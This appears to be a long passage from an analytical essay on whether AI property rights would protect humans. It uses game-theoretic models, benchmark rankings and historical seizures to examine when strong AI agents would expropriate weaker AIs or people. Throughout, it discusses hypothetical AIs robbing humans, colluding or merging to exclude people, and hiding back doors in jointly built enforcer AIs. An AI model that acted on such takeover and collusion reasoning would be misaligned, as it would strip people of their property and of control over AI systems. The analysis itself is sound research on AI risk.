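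Let d be the agent's discount factor, meaning that it values each period at d times the one before. Let q be how much taking now raises its chance of being expropriated later. For example, q is 0.5 if holding back would keep the agent safe and taking would give it an even chance of losing everything.

Added up over its strong periods, the agent's gain from taking is 1.875(1 − d^n)/(1 − d). Its expected loss after it declines is 10q·d^n/(1 − d). The denominators cancel, so taking pays when

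1.875(1 − d^n) > 10q·d^n.

The table shows the largest n for which a risk-neutral agent does better by holding back.

| Discount factor | q = 1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 periods | 3 periods | 1 period |
| 0.9 | 17 periods | 12 periods | 4 periods |
| 0.99 | 183 periods | 129 periods | 42 periods |

An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 that expects to stay strong for 20 periods will therefore take from the weak, even if it is certain that others will later take everything from it. Risk aversion raises the limits somewhat, from 17, 12 and 4 periods to 23, 17 and 7 for an agent with square-root utility and the same discount factor. In case 2, where taking adds to total wealth, the risk-neutral agent's limits fall to 12, 8 and 2.

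The quantity d^n is the share of the agent's discounted future that comes after its decline. When q is 1, the agent takes if this share is below 0.158, which is also the risk-neutral break-even probability in case 1. An agent that knows it will spend 20 percent of its discounted future among the weak therefore makes the same choice as one with a 20 percent chance of being weak throughout.

A predictable decline can protect the weak better than uncertainty does. In case 2, a 0.2 chance of landing in the bottom two was too low to make a risk-neutral agent reject the threshold rule. But if an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 expects to decline after nine periods, a 0.39 share of its discounted future comes after the decline. That is above the break-even point of 0.273, so this agent would choose the blind rule.

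The value of q depends on whether the agents adopt a rule or make a single seizure. If they adopt a threshold rule that nobody can repeal, q is 1, because the same rule will take their income when they fall below the threshold. A single seizure only sets an example, which later agents may not follow. Patient agents therefore have a further reason to prefer the blind rule when the choice is permanent, as Brennan and Buchanan would expect, although here the agents know what will happen to them.

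If an agent expects later AIs to take whatever they like no matter how it behaves now, its q is zero. It then has no reason to hold back, even if it is very patient and about to decline.

The calculation also assumes a constant ratio of two weak agents to eight strong ones. If obsolete agents keep their property while new ones keep arriving, the weak may become much more numerous. With equal numbers of weak and strong agents, each strong agent would gain 7.5 credits per period by taking. At a discount factor of 0.9, the limits would drop to 8, 4 and 1 periods. Strong agents would thus have more to gain by taking from obsolete agents as the obsolete agents' share of total wealth grew.

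### Whether one seizure leads to another

Assadi cites Andrew Jackson's treatment of the Cherokees as one example of a seizure that affected later behavior. The Cherokees had made treaties with the US government and had taken up modern farming, but Jackson's administration took their land and sent them to Oklahoma. By Assadi's account, tribes farther west then had good reason not to trust American offers, which made the wars against them longer and more expensive.

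That was a cost to the United States, but it is not the cost in the formula. The settlers who received Cherokee land did not become the next people to lose theirs, so for them q was close to zero. Grace explains that when an obvious boundary separates the victims from everyone else, the seizure looks like a special case, and people on the safe side have less reason to expect another. The boundary between humans and AIs could work the same way, and a rule that protected AIs but not humans would rely on that boundary.

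Filan proposed a test based on human behavior. People now have reason to think that AIs may overtake them. If fear of precedent were a strong motive, they might stop killing pigs in the hope that AIs would later spare humans. Few have done so. Assadi replied that most people have never thought about this, while AIs will know from the start that better AIs are coming. But Filan's impression is that most people who work on AI risk aren't vegetarians either. They may doubt that a future AI would care how humans had treated pigs, and AIs might have similar doubts about their own successors.

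Precedent can also make the system fragile. Filan imagined that each AI has a 0.5 percent chance of attempting expropriation. If a hundred AIs acted independently, the chance that at least one would try is 39 percent. Once one succeeded, the others would have less to gain from holding back, because their property would already be less secure. Assadi called this somewhat concerning and suggested that the AIs might police one another.

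### If progress ends

An AI has no reason to fear becoming obsolete if nothing better can follow it. Filan suggested that AIs might eventually get as much as physics allows out of each atom. Assadi thinks that is a long way off, and that the economy would keep changing anyway. Much past growth came from better ways of running large organizations, which do not depend on discoveries in physics. Fashions also change, so the AIs that are best at making Silly Bandz (rubber bracelets shaped like animals) might not be the best at making whatever children want next.

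If fashions change, an AI that loses its work to one fad may regain it with the next, so its rank would go up and down instead of only falling. It would then have to weigh its chance of being weak against its break-even probability, as the original ten agents did.

If everyone knows which generation will be the last, restraint also fails in the generations before it. Suppose everyone knows that the C AIs will be the last. The C AIs have no successors to fear, so they take from the B AIs. The B AIs know that this will happen whatever they do, which makes their q zero, so they take from the A AIs. By the same reasoning, the A AIs take from the humans.

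Restraint may survive if nobody knows when progress will end. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 that expects to decline after 10 periods will hold back in case 1 if q is at least 0.35. If an ordinary successor would follow the agent's example exactly, but a final generation would take from it regardless, the agent will hold back as long as it thinks the chance that its successors are the final generation is at most 65 percent.

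Assadi's other answer, for AIs that never become obsolete, was that weaker AIs might refuse to work for the same wages after a seizure. This is a threat of punishment, so it doesn't depend on stronger AIs expecting to decline.

Progress could also be so fast that one AI outgrows everybody else before a rival can catch up. Assadi accepts that property rights would do little to restrain such an AI, because it would not need anyone else's cooperation. The essay discusses whether AIs could cause this by improving their own software. In the model it draws on, progress accelerates if software efficiency doubles more than once each time total research effort doubles, and dies out if it doubles less than once. Assadi thought recent AI progress was about as likely as not to meet the first condition. But chips and outside data would be scarce during such an acceleration, so Assadi put its chance at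 only 5 to 10 percent.

Evidence from later in 2026 suggests that estimate is low. According to Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, the evaluation group METR studied Anthropic from August to October and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with AI responsible for roughly 80 percent of the speedup. The data could reflect a single jump or the start of a continuing acceleration. Faster progress would make each model obsolete sooner, giving it more reason to protect the weak. But it would also make it more likely that one developer's AIs pull so far ahead that nobody overtakes them.

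### If old AIs can be upgraded

AIs might avoid becoming obsolete by upgrading themselves. Filan pointed out that developers can record an AI's training data and inspect all of its artificial neurons, and could design it to be easy to improve. Human brains did not evolve to be upgraded. An AI that could always be updated might stay useful forever and never end up in the humans' position.

Assadi asked why humans could not be upgraded as well, and suggested that digital copies of human minds might be as easy to modify as AIs. Upgrading would help humans by making them productive again, but it would not give AIs any new reason to protect unproductive people. Anyone who could not or did not want to be upgraded would still be at risk.

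It also matters who pays for upgrades. If an AI has to buy them from its savings, it needs those savings to be safe, and it could lose its place among the strong if a seizure makes property less secure. This risk is smaller if its developer provides upgrades for free.

Assadi also mentioned that AIs might want to retire and enjoy their wealth, but did not want to rely on this. Filan thought developers would prefer to build AIs without that wish.

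### Models fall behind while developers stay near the top

The leading AI model is usually overtaken within months. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and according to *The Epoch Brief* of July 2026, the next-longest lead lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead had changed 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

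The race was less open than these figures suggest. With Epoch's record-setting models sorted by release date, eight of the 17 changes were from one OpenAI model to another, and the other nine were between developers. From February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4, to June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead, the following developers had the top model.

| Developer | Days with the top model | Share of the period |
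|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 668 | 80% |
| Anthropic | 124 | 15% |
| Google | 39 | 5% |

The leading models have stayed close since then. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with a score of 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, as Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By November, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the top two were Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Globaia counts 12 times that the lead passed from one developer to another between GPT-4 and Fable 5.2.

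Which model is ahead also depends on the test. GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's overall index but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering, and it was 5 points behind on another general index (Artificial Analysis, *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark but judged it bad at software engineering. An agent that led one of these rankings could not be sure of winning a fight over credits.

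However, an agent choosing an ownership rule needs to know how likely it is to end up near the bottom, not just whether it will lose first place. Falling from first place to near the bottom can take months. GPT-5 led Epoch's index when OpenAI released it in August 2025. By May 19, 2026, just over nine months later, eight developers, including OpenAI, had released models with higher scores. GPT-5 would have ranked ninth in a group of ten made up of those developers' best models, GPT-5 and one weaker model.

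If each period is a month, n is therefore about nine for a model like GPT-5. With a monthly discount factor of 0.9, the model values a credit a year from now at only 28 percent of a credit today. An agent this impatient should hold back in case 1 if q is 0.5 but not if q is 0.1. With a monthly factor of 0.99, it should hold back at either value of q. So models already decline fast enough for Assadi's argument to work on patient agents, even if they think precedent has only a modest effect.

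The best model from a leading developer has been at much less risk of falling far in the rankings. Between March 2023 and August 2026, OpenAI's best model never ranked below third among the best models from each developer. The order further down has also been fairly predictable. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. It also finds that models with openly available weights (the numbers a model learns in training) have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

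Benchmarks do not directly measure the power to seize or defend property, and small differences in score may be noise. But computing power would also matter in a conflict over property, and a developer with a large supply can give it to each new model. That would make the developer's position even more stable than the scores suggest.

### Whether the agent is a model, a line of models or a goal

Whether an AI agent should expect to be overtaken therefore depends on what the agent is. If it is one fixed set of weights, it will almost certainly decline, and soon. But the formula assumes that it will still exist and own property afterwards, and its developer might switch it off instead. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 declines after nine periods and then runs for a limited time before shutdown. In case 1, it should hold back only if it expects to run for at least four periods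 after its decline when q is 1, or at least nine when q is 0.5. If its developer shuts it down on the day its replacement arrives, it won't be around to suffer from any bad example it set.

The agent might instead be a line of models, in which each new version inherits the credits of the one before. Its future rank would then depend on how its developer does against competitors rather than on its age, so its choice of rule depends on its chance of landing in the bottom two. OpenAI's record would put that chance well below 0.158, so a risk-neutral agent in OpenAI's position would choose the threshold rule even in case 1.

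The agent may also care about a goal that others can pursue just as well. In *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, Grace distinguishes wanting something for yourself from wanting it to happen, whoever brings it about. An AI that wants to own credits loses when a successor takes them, but one that wants paperclips may not mind if the successor also spends the credits on paperclips.

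How much this matters depends on who gets the credits. If one of the eight agents that are strong after the AI's decline shares the AI's goal, that agent receives an eighth of what survives the seizure, or about 0.94 of the 10 credits. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a q of 1, the limit for holding back then drops only from 17 periods to 16. If all eight share the AI's goal, only the wasted quarter counts as a loss to the AI, and the limit drops to 8 periods.

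Assadi expects the values of AIs to drift as developers build new kinds and copy the most successful ones. A neural network does not store its values in a separate file that a developer could carry over unchanged to the next model. Assadi makes this point to explain why humans will need property rights even if the first AIs are well aligned, but it also gives an AI reason to worry about its successors' values.

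Other parts of Assadi's proposal could reduce that worry. Assadi argues that if AIs can demand wages, developers will have to train them to hand over much of their earnings willingly, since developers could not otherwise recover their costs. If that training succeeds, an obsolete AI may have few savings to protect. It may also care less about losing them, because the AIs that replace it will want the same developer to have the money.

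## Whether the strong can exclude the weakest and still protect themselves

An agent that fears losing its place needs a rule that protects it only down to the lowest rank it might reach. If another agent is sure to rank lower still, the first can support taking that agent's credits at no risk to itself. The constitutional argument avoids this result only by assuming that the weakest are parties to the choice and that their consent counts.

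### Eight agents that cannot fall to the bottom

Suppose everyone knows which two of the ten agents will finish last, perhaps because they run on old chips that nobody can replace. The upgrades shuffle the other eight at random, so each is equally likely to finish anywhere from first to eighth. These eight meet without the other two and decide how many agents their ownership rule will protect. As before, protected agents take everything from unprotected ones and share it equally. The table shows what each of the eight can expect.

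| Agents protected | Expected income, case 1 | Expected income, case 2 | Lowest possible income |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Top eight | 11.875 | 13.75 | 11.875 or 13.75 |
| Top six | 11.25 | 15 | 0 |

If the rule protects the top eight, each of them gets more than 10 credits whatever its final rank, so its attitude to risk makes no difference. Even maximin, which selected the blind rule in the original example, now selects the threshold rule, because the worst-placed of the eight gets 11.875 credits in case 1 instead of 10.

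Uncertainty limits how many agents the eight will exclude. In case 1 they would not protect only the top six, because each would face a one in four chance of losing everything and would have a lower expected income. In case 2 a risk-neutral agent would protect only the top six, but one with square-root utility would not. So uncertainty among the eight can protect whoever finishes seventh and eighth, but not the two agents below the eight.

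Those two would reject the rule if their consent were required. But the eight can agree unanimously without them, because Buchanan and Tullock require unanimity within a group and take the group's membership as given.

The eight might hesitate to exclude the two if the test that identifies the weakest makes mistakes. In case 1, a risk-neutral agent would still exclude them if its own chance of failing the test by accident was below 0.158. For a square-root agent, the limit is 0.082.

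An agent that expects to become obsolete has more reason to worry, because a rule that protects only useful agents would eventually stop protecting it. But AIs could base protection on a feature they keep after they stop being useful, such as being an AI. They could also protect every agent that has ever passed a certain test. That rule would cover obsolete AIs but exclude agents that could never pass, as literacy and property tests once excluded people from voting.

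### Lines that stand out

To carry out a seizure, agents must agree on whom to rob and where to stop. Each one's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. People in this position often converge on a focal point, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) describes as an action or outcome likely to stand out to those involved. For example, if one of sixteen boxes is red and two people win a prize only by picking the same box, they will probably both pick the red one. The economist Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that focal points are especially important when many outcomes could be stable.

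Assadi regards existing property rights as a focal point of this kind. They can hold without affection, shared values, equal military strength or even trade, as long as everyone expects everyone else to respect them. They also don't seem to come from human instinct, since hunter-gatherers typically made skilled hunters share their kills and ridiculed, shunned or sometimes murdered those who refused. AIs without human instincts might therefore respect property too.

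AIs might also converge on a different rule for who may own property. Assadi considers three alternatives: a single dominant AI owns everything, only agents with superhuman skill at coordination may own property, or only AIs may own it. AIs would switch to one of these if they gained more from it than they lost by switching.

### One AI that needs nobody else

A single AI that could do everything alone would have no coordination problem and no reason to keep anyone else's property safe. Assadi thinks such an AI is unlikely, partly because of the low odds already mentioned for runaway software progress and partly because AI abilities are uneven. Among people, skill at one mental task predicts skill at others, which psychologists call the positive manifold. AIs show a similar pattern, but different skills go together. When Assadi was writing, the best models beat nearly all professional programmers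 at contest problems but could not fully replace junior developers. Assadi infers that AIs will work alongside people for a long time, under human contracts and laws, before they surpass people at everything. That period will be shorter if AIs fill the gaps in their abilities quickly.

The online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a page, *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, that responds to the idea of relying on property rights. The page treats a single dominant AI as plausible but hard to predict. It also describes how several AIs could create one, either by jointly building a successor that pursues a combination of their goals or by fusing their minds to avoid competing. The AIs involved would then not have to fear one another, and people would have no part in the deal.

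In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan raised the idea of undiscovered forms of coordination. Assadi mentioned merging as one that people discuss, but saw no use for it. Avoiding a war over property would be an obvious use. The AIs would still have to trust the design of the merged mind, so merging into a single AI depends on how well they can already coordinate.

### Only the best coordinators

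Assadi gives the two standard reasons why even fully rational parties can fail to strike a deal that would help them both. They may be unable to prove how strong they are without giving away an advantage, and they may be unable to stop their future selves from breaking the agreement. Reading a neural network's weights does not reveal what it will do, even to the network itself, so AIs may not be able to solve both problems by showing one another their source code, as some people expect them to. AIs could instead build a "treaty bot", a jointly designed AI that enforces their agreement, but one party might hide a back door in it that a less capable party might be unable to detect.

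*If Anyone Builds It* is more optimistic that AIs could trust one another. Two AIs might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves to be easier to inspect, or oversee the building of a third AI that represents them both. People could not join these arrangements, because they could not tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

The disagreement affects q, which in the earlier formula is how much taking now raises an agent's chance of losing its own property later. If AIs can judge one another only by past behaviour, an AI that robs people looks dangerous to other AIs. If they can read one another's minds, they may see that it would rob a person but never an AI, in which case q falls towards zero. Mind-reading does less to weaken the fear of successors than the fear of rivals, because an AI cannot inspect a successor that nobody has built yet. Unless it has a say in the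 design, it still has to guess how later generations will treat it.

Assadi also doubts that a large gap in coordination skill leads to theft. A man selling ice cream on the beach may never understand Amazon's corporate structure or the software that manages its workers, yet Amazon does not take his ice cream. That is a fair point about companies, but the government they both live under would punish the theft, and Amazon can't rewrite the law whenever it likes. AIs strong enough to choose the ownership rule would be in the government's position.

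In the interview, Filan drew a general principle from the ice-cream seller example, that anyone who can understand basic trade gets basic property rights, even if others use more advanced arrangements. Assadi agreed, provided that both sides started out in the same property system. But Filan thought it would be an odd coincidence if people had already made every great leap in coordination. The next leap might be the ability to simulate a business partner accurately enough to find out whether he would commit fraud.

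The number of capability leaps still to come affects which AIs have reason to be afraid. If only one remains, the AIs that make it can exclude all the others without fearing anyone stronger. If several remain, the AIs that make the next one may still worry about those that make the one after. Assadi added that AIs without the latest ability might still be useful and might object to being excluded.

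### Only AIs

A rule that protects only AIs would exclude people however useful or well organised they were. Assadi gives several reasons to doubt that AIs would settle on it. Most natural divisions don't lead to war, and most wars don't aim at extermination. Wars of extermination usually involve an irrational ideology, or threats that one side made as a deterrent and then felt it had to carry out. AIs trained on human culture may also have more in common with some people than with some other AIs, so a conflict could well have people and AIs on both sides.

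Assadi makes an exception for AIs that people hold as slaves. Their shared lack of rights would make the boundary between AIs and humans stand out. Slave revolts have sometimes led to indiscriminate killing, as when Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French in Haiti in 1804.

*If Anyone Builds It* gives a much simpler account of how an AI-only rule might work. In this account, two AIs agree that neither will touch the other's things without a deal. Their agreement doesn't have to recognize that most of the Earth belongs to people, who could not put up much of a fight. An AI that robbed people wouldn't get a reputation for theft among other AIs, just as you wouldn't consider a farmer a thief and refuse to do business with him because he took eggs from his hen.

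The farmer's neighbours can ignore the hen because she was never part of the system that protects them. Nobody recorded the eggs as hers, borrowed against them or promised to buy them from her. But people would own shares in the same companies as AIs and hold their property under the same laws. Assadi argues that taking people's property could harm AIs too, by disrupting capital markets as a whole and hurting the AIs that trade with the victims.

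But this kind of protection may not last. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a city where the law gives mice most of the property and the final say on every big decision, which they make by running across a board marked with options. Nobody could predict when the arrangement would collapse, but we would expect the human residents to end up with nearly all the power. AIs could likewise separate their affairs from people's before taking anything, and the more they could take, the more reason they would have to do so.

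### What the treatment of animals shows

People take almost anything they want from much weaker animals. Assadi thinks this tells us little about AIs, because animals cannot understand an offer. Following an argument by Katja Grace, Assadi points out that ants could clean the insides of pipes if we could bargain with them. We might give mosquitoes fake blood in exchange for not biting us. AIs will be able to talk to people, so they won't face this obstacle.

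Filan replied that a very advanced AI might see people much as we see ants. We understand companies and contracts, but we might not understand the arrangements AIs use among themselves, and explaining even a simple task to us might be more trouble than it was worth.

He also objected that many animals do seem to understand one right, the right not to be killed, and people don't grant it to them. Assadi answered that animals don't respect that right either, and that chickens spare people only because they are too weak to kill them. Filan was not satisfied, because Assadi had argued that the strong spare the weak out of fear of someone stronger, not in return for good behaviour. By that reasoning, whether pigs are peaceful should not matter.

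Filan is right that fear of a successor doesn't require anything from the weak. But reciprocity could still give agents a clear limit on whom to protect. A rule that protected everyone able to understand and keep it would include AIs of every generation, working or not, and most people, but not ants or pigs. An AI could support such a rule out of fear for its own future without worrying about how people treat livestock. Assadi thought it plausible that many more people would be vegetarian if animals never attacked one another, but admitted to having no real idea.

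Even this generous line would exclude infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities, who can't agree to a rule or keep one on purpose.

### Tasmania and the Cherokees

Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible historical example of a total expropriation that served the interests of those who carried it out. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost many technologies, though scholars dispute how many. British settlers, who were far stronger, arrived around 1800. By Assadi's account, the Tasmanians lived in family bands and had no government with which the settlers could negotiate. The settlers killed most of them and sent the survivors to a penal colony, where they gradually died out. One group of descendants survives through Tasmanian women whom seal hunters took as wives.

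Assadi thinks this case differs from that of AI because the gap in capability was enormous from the start and the two sides had never shared a property system. If AIs develop gradually, the gap will become that large only after AIs and people have lived under the same laws for a long time.

The Cherokees are harder to explain this way. They had signed treaties, taken up modern farming and set up a government similar to the American one, yet they still lost their land. Assadi blames Andrew Jackson's racism and the US government's inability to keep settlers out. But a group can remain excluded even when excluding it harms the country as a whole, and the settlers who took the land knew they would never be Cherokee, so they could not be excluded on that basis.

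Assadi prefers Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy. Jefferson reasoned that tribes that hunted or used low-yield farming needed a great deal of land, and would need perhaps a tenth of it if they adopted modern farming. The government would offer them ploughs and training, pressure them into giving up the rest of their land, and recognise their borders around what they kept. Assadi described this to Filan as a "semi-coerced sale" that was economically rational, though not necessarily just.

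In terms of the ten-agent example, Jefferson offered the tribes a floor. Assadi also cites other conquerors who took less than everything. Members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and the royal house of Hyderabad kept its lands throughout British rule in India. The Mongols planned to kill the people of conquered China and turn their fields into pasture, until the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to collect taxes instead. These examples support the claim that a rational conqueror leaves the conquered with something, but not that it leaves them with everything, as a capability-blind right requires.

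When Filan asked about partial losses, Assadi agreed that taking some of a weaker group's property isn't always irrational, and expected some future wars and revolutions to involve it. Assadi put the risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 percent if AIs have property rights and perhaps twice that if they don't.

### Hume's powerless creatures

In 1751, the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined an extreme case, a rational species living among people but so weak in body and mind that it could never make us feel its resentment. Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerablity Objection*, quotes Hume's conclusion that we "should not, properly speaking, lie under any restraint of justice" towards these creatures. They could own nothing securely, since our "permission is the only tenure" by which they would hold their possessions (quoted in *Hume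 on Resentment*).

Hume's creatures are rational, so we could presumably talk to them and offer them work. But the ability to communicate, which Assadi considers so important, doesn't give them rights, because they can't hit back. Hume imagined only two groups, the creatures and us. Assadi adds a third, the stronger agents that will come later, and the powerless benefit only if those now in charge fear that group's arrival.

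Hume thought the "laws of humanity" would still require people to treat the creatures gently. Sugden argues that Hume saw duties of humanity as no less binding than duties of justice, and notes that parishes in Hume's Britain had to support the destitute by law. The two differ in origin, because we feel duties of humanity out of natural sympathy for others, while duties of justice begin with self-interest. An AI that lacked sympathy would therefore have only duties of justice.

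Hume also saw how easily people could misuse his example. The strong decide who counts as powerless, and they have an interest in including people who aren't. Hume wrote that Europeans in the Americas had been tempted to regard native peoples as creatures of this kind, and had therefore thrown off the restraints of justice and even of humanity.

David Gauthier took a similar view of who is outside the contract. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he wrote that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities fall "beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". Peter Vallentyne's summary, quoted in Van Schoelandt's *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* (2022), adds children and future generations to the list. They offer today's able adults nothing that those adults couldn't get without their agreement.

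### A game in which the strong share with the weakest

In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf (2011) tried to show that self-interested agents could protect the vulnerable. He argued that agents can agree to rules for their mutual benefit without requiring everyone who benefits to contribute. In *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, Eriksson (2022) sets out the game behind this argument and explains why she thinks it falls short.

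The game has many rounds, and nobody knows which will be the last. In each round, chance makes every agent one of three things:

- A provider produces a good and decides how much of it to offer a partner.
- An active recipient can accept the offer or destroy the good.
- An inactive recipient can do nothing.

An agent is guilty if it has ever offered an innocent partner less than half, and innocent otherwise. Providers give half to the innocent and nothing to the guilty, and active recipients reject whatever a guilty provider offers. Sharing with inactive recipients can then be an equilibrium, meaning no agent gains by being the only one to stop.

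Agents accept this arrangement because they will sometimes be inactive themselves. Vanderschraaf checked the case of an unlucky agent that meets only inactive recipients whenever it is a provider. Even this agent does better when everyone shares with inactive recipients, provided that it is inactive more than 29.29 percent of the time. An agent with square-root utility is indifferent between half a good for certain and an all-or-nothing gamble when the chance of getting nothing is the same 29.29 percent, since 1 − √(1/2) = 0.2929.

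Eriksson objects that agents who are sometimes inactive could protect one another and leave out those who are always inactive. In an example with ten agents, two are permanently inactive. In each round, five of the other eight are providers, two are active recipients and one is temporarily inactive. Their roles are random, as is who meets whom. Each provider produces 10 credits.

| Whom providers share with | Average income of each of the eight | Their lowest income in any round | Income of the permanently inactive |
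|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Everyone except the permanently inactive | 6.25 | 5 | 0 |
| Active recipients only | 6.25 | 0 | 0 |

Any risk-averse agent among the eight prefers the middle rule. Under that rule, the agent never gets less than it would by sharing with everyone, and it sometimes gets twice as much.

The rule that excludes the two is also easier to enforce. When everyone shares with everyone, a provider that cheats an inactive partner gains 5 credits at once. It is then guilty and earns credits only when it meets inactive partners, who can't punish it, so its average income falls from 5 to 3.75. A risk-neutral provider that values each round at δ times the one before will keep sharing only if δ is at least 0.8. Under the middle rule, cheating a temporarily inactive partner cuts a provider's average income from 6.25 to 3.75, so a δ of about 0.67 is enough.

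Sharing with everyone also fails if too many agents are permanently inactive. Suppose four of ten agents are, and each round five of the other six are providers and one is an active recipient. A guilty agent would average 6.67 credits, more than the 5 it would get by sharing, so even a perfectly patient agent would cheat. Sugden finds a similar limit in a game where workers support whichever of them is sick. Self-interested workers will keep supporting members who can never contribute, as long as those members are few.

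Punishment can sustain almost any rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Agents could also enforce exclusion by treating anyone who shared with the permanently inactive as guilty. Vanderschraaf's game therefore shows that self-interested agents can keep a rule that protects the weakest, but not that they would choose it. Van Schoelandt distinguishes three claims: that protection is impossible, that nobody can guarantee it, and that it is improbable. The game refutes the first, but the third is the one that matters for predicting which rule AI agents would adopt.

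Sugden offers one account of how the weakest might still be included in a scheme of mutual aid. Two self-interested agents would not start such a scheme if one of them could never help. But once a scheme exists among the able, people may come to interpret its rule as requiring help only from healthy members who are able to give it. Self-interest then sustains this wider rule. That reinterpretation relies on habit or compassion, so it might not happen among AIs that had neither.

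Eriksson notes that exclusion also requires agents to tell who is permanently inactive. If they can't, they must share with all inactive partners or with none. She thinks a severe and permanent disability is usually easy to identify in people. How easy it would be to identify permanent inactivity in AI agents would depend on how well test scores predict what an agent will be able to do after several upgrades.

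### Which lines are likely to last

A line protects the agents inside it only if they can all see where it is and don't expect to end up outside it. The table compares four possible lines from the point of view of an AI that expects to become obsolete.

| Who may keep their property | Could the AI lose its protection? | How easy is the line to see? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that still do useful work | Yes | Fairly easy, from what they produce |
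| The best coordinators | Yes, if later AIs coordinate better | Hard |
| AIs | No | Easy, unless people become digital |
| Anyone able to keep the rule | Not just by becoming obsolete | Fairly easy |

Assadi's argument works well against a rule that bases protection on usefulness and reasonably well against one that bases it on coordination. It is weakest against a rule that protects only AIs, because the line between AIs and everyone else is the easiest to see and no AI can lose its protection by becoming weaker. If AIs could read one another's minds, they would have even less reason to worry about the example they set by robbing people.

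An AI-only rule could still worry some AIs if it made a further division more likely. Suppose changing the ownership rule takes more than half of the votes, and agents that lose their property also lose their votes. Of the eight strong agents, one developer built five and another built three, and agents from the same developer always vote together. If the eight exclude the two weakest, the five will hold a majority of the remaining votes and can rob the three. The three foresee this and vote against excluding anyone, which leaves the five one vote short of the six they need. The two weakest would likewise refuse to help the five rob the three, because the five could then rob them too.

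If each developer had built four of the eight, neither group could outvote the other once the two weakest were excluded. Both groups could then safely vote to exclude them, and the weakest would have no allies. If the two weakest had no votes, the five could rob all the others from the start.

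## Whether the rule holds after ranks are known

Agents that do not know their rank may agree to protect everyone, but they eventually learn it. In case 1 of the ten-agent example, all ten vote for the blind rule because each has a 0.2 chance of landing in the bottom two. After the upgrades, eight of them know that they are safe. Each of the eight can now gain 1.875 credits per period by joining the others in robbing the two weakest, and no longer faces the risk that led it to vote for the rule.

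Great powers could face the same temptation. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a case in which the United States and China each hold 10 units of resources and have an even chance of using AI to dominate the other. The winner would get 10,000 units and the loser 1. If each side's utility is the logarithm of its resources, each would value this gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much prefer to agree on 5,000 each. But once one side is sure it can win, it would get 5,000 fewer units by keeping the agreement.

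A power that signed because it disliked risk would also be careful about cheating. If a failed attempt left it with 1 unit, it would need a better than 92 percent chance of success for cheating to be worthwhile, while a risk-neutral power would need only about 50 percent.

### How Buchanan's contract follows the balance of power

In *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, the fifth chapter of *The Limits of Liberty*, Buchanan argued that people who inherit a contract have the same economic motive to break it as those who signed it. But the signers feel bound by conscience to keep their word, and their children may not. In his illustration, 0.001 percent of behaviour violates the contract in the first generation and 0.01 percent in the second, with the same spending on enforcement. A generation of AI agents may last only months, so most agents living under an ownership rule could soon be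 ones that never voted for it.

Buchanan suggested that people judge an inherited contract against the range of terms they think they could get if everyone renegotiated it today, which he called their "renegotiation expectations". People whose present rights fall within that range are more likely to comply willingly, which makes the contract easier to enforce.

His example has two people, A and B. Under anarchy, A would end up with 10 units and B with 2. They agree to disarm, which leaves A with 15 and B with 7, so each gains 5. Years later, A comes to think that anarchy would now give them 6 each. By that estimate, the contract gives A 9 more than anarchy would but B only 1 more, so B has little to lose by breaking it. A may therefore accept new terms that give A 13 and B 9.

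Suppose B would certainly keep the new terms but might break the old ones and return them both to anarchy. A gets 13 under the new terms, compared with 15 if the old terms hold and 6 if they collapse. The new terms are therefore better for A on average when the chance of collapse is above 2/9, or about 22 percent.

In a larger group, A relies on an enforcer to punish violations, and can ignore the others' growing strength as long as the enforcer does so. But Buchanan thought enforcers may become reluctant to punish violations as legal rights move further from what people could keep without law.

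Buchanan also predicted that people who own a lot of property would be more willing to renegotiate than people whose wealth comes from their own abilities. A capable person can expect to do fairly well under new terms, while someone who inherited land may have little else to bargain with. He thought this partly explained why heirs to large fortunes often seem interested in justice. People living on investments in an AI-run economy and an obsolete AI living on its savings would both be in the heirs' position.

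### The example in reverse

B does better in Buchanan's example because B has grown stronger. The lower half of the table extends his example to the opposite case, in which A and B start as equals and A then becomes stronger.

| | Anarchy (A, B) | Contract (A, B) | A's gain from the contract | B's gain from the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan: original terms | 10, 2 | 15, 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Buchanan: B catches up | 6, 6 | 15, 7 | 9 | 1 |
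| Buchanan: new terms | 6, 6 | 13, 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Extension: original terms | 6, 6 | 11, 11 | 5 | 5 |
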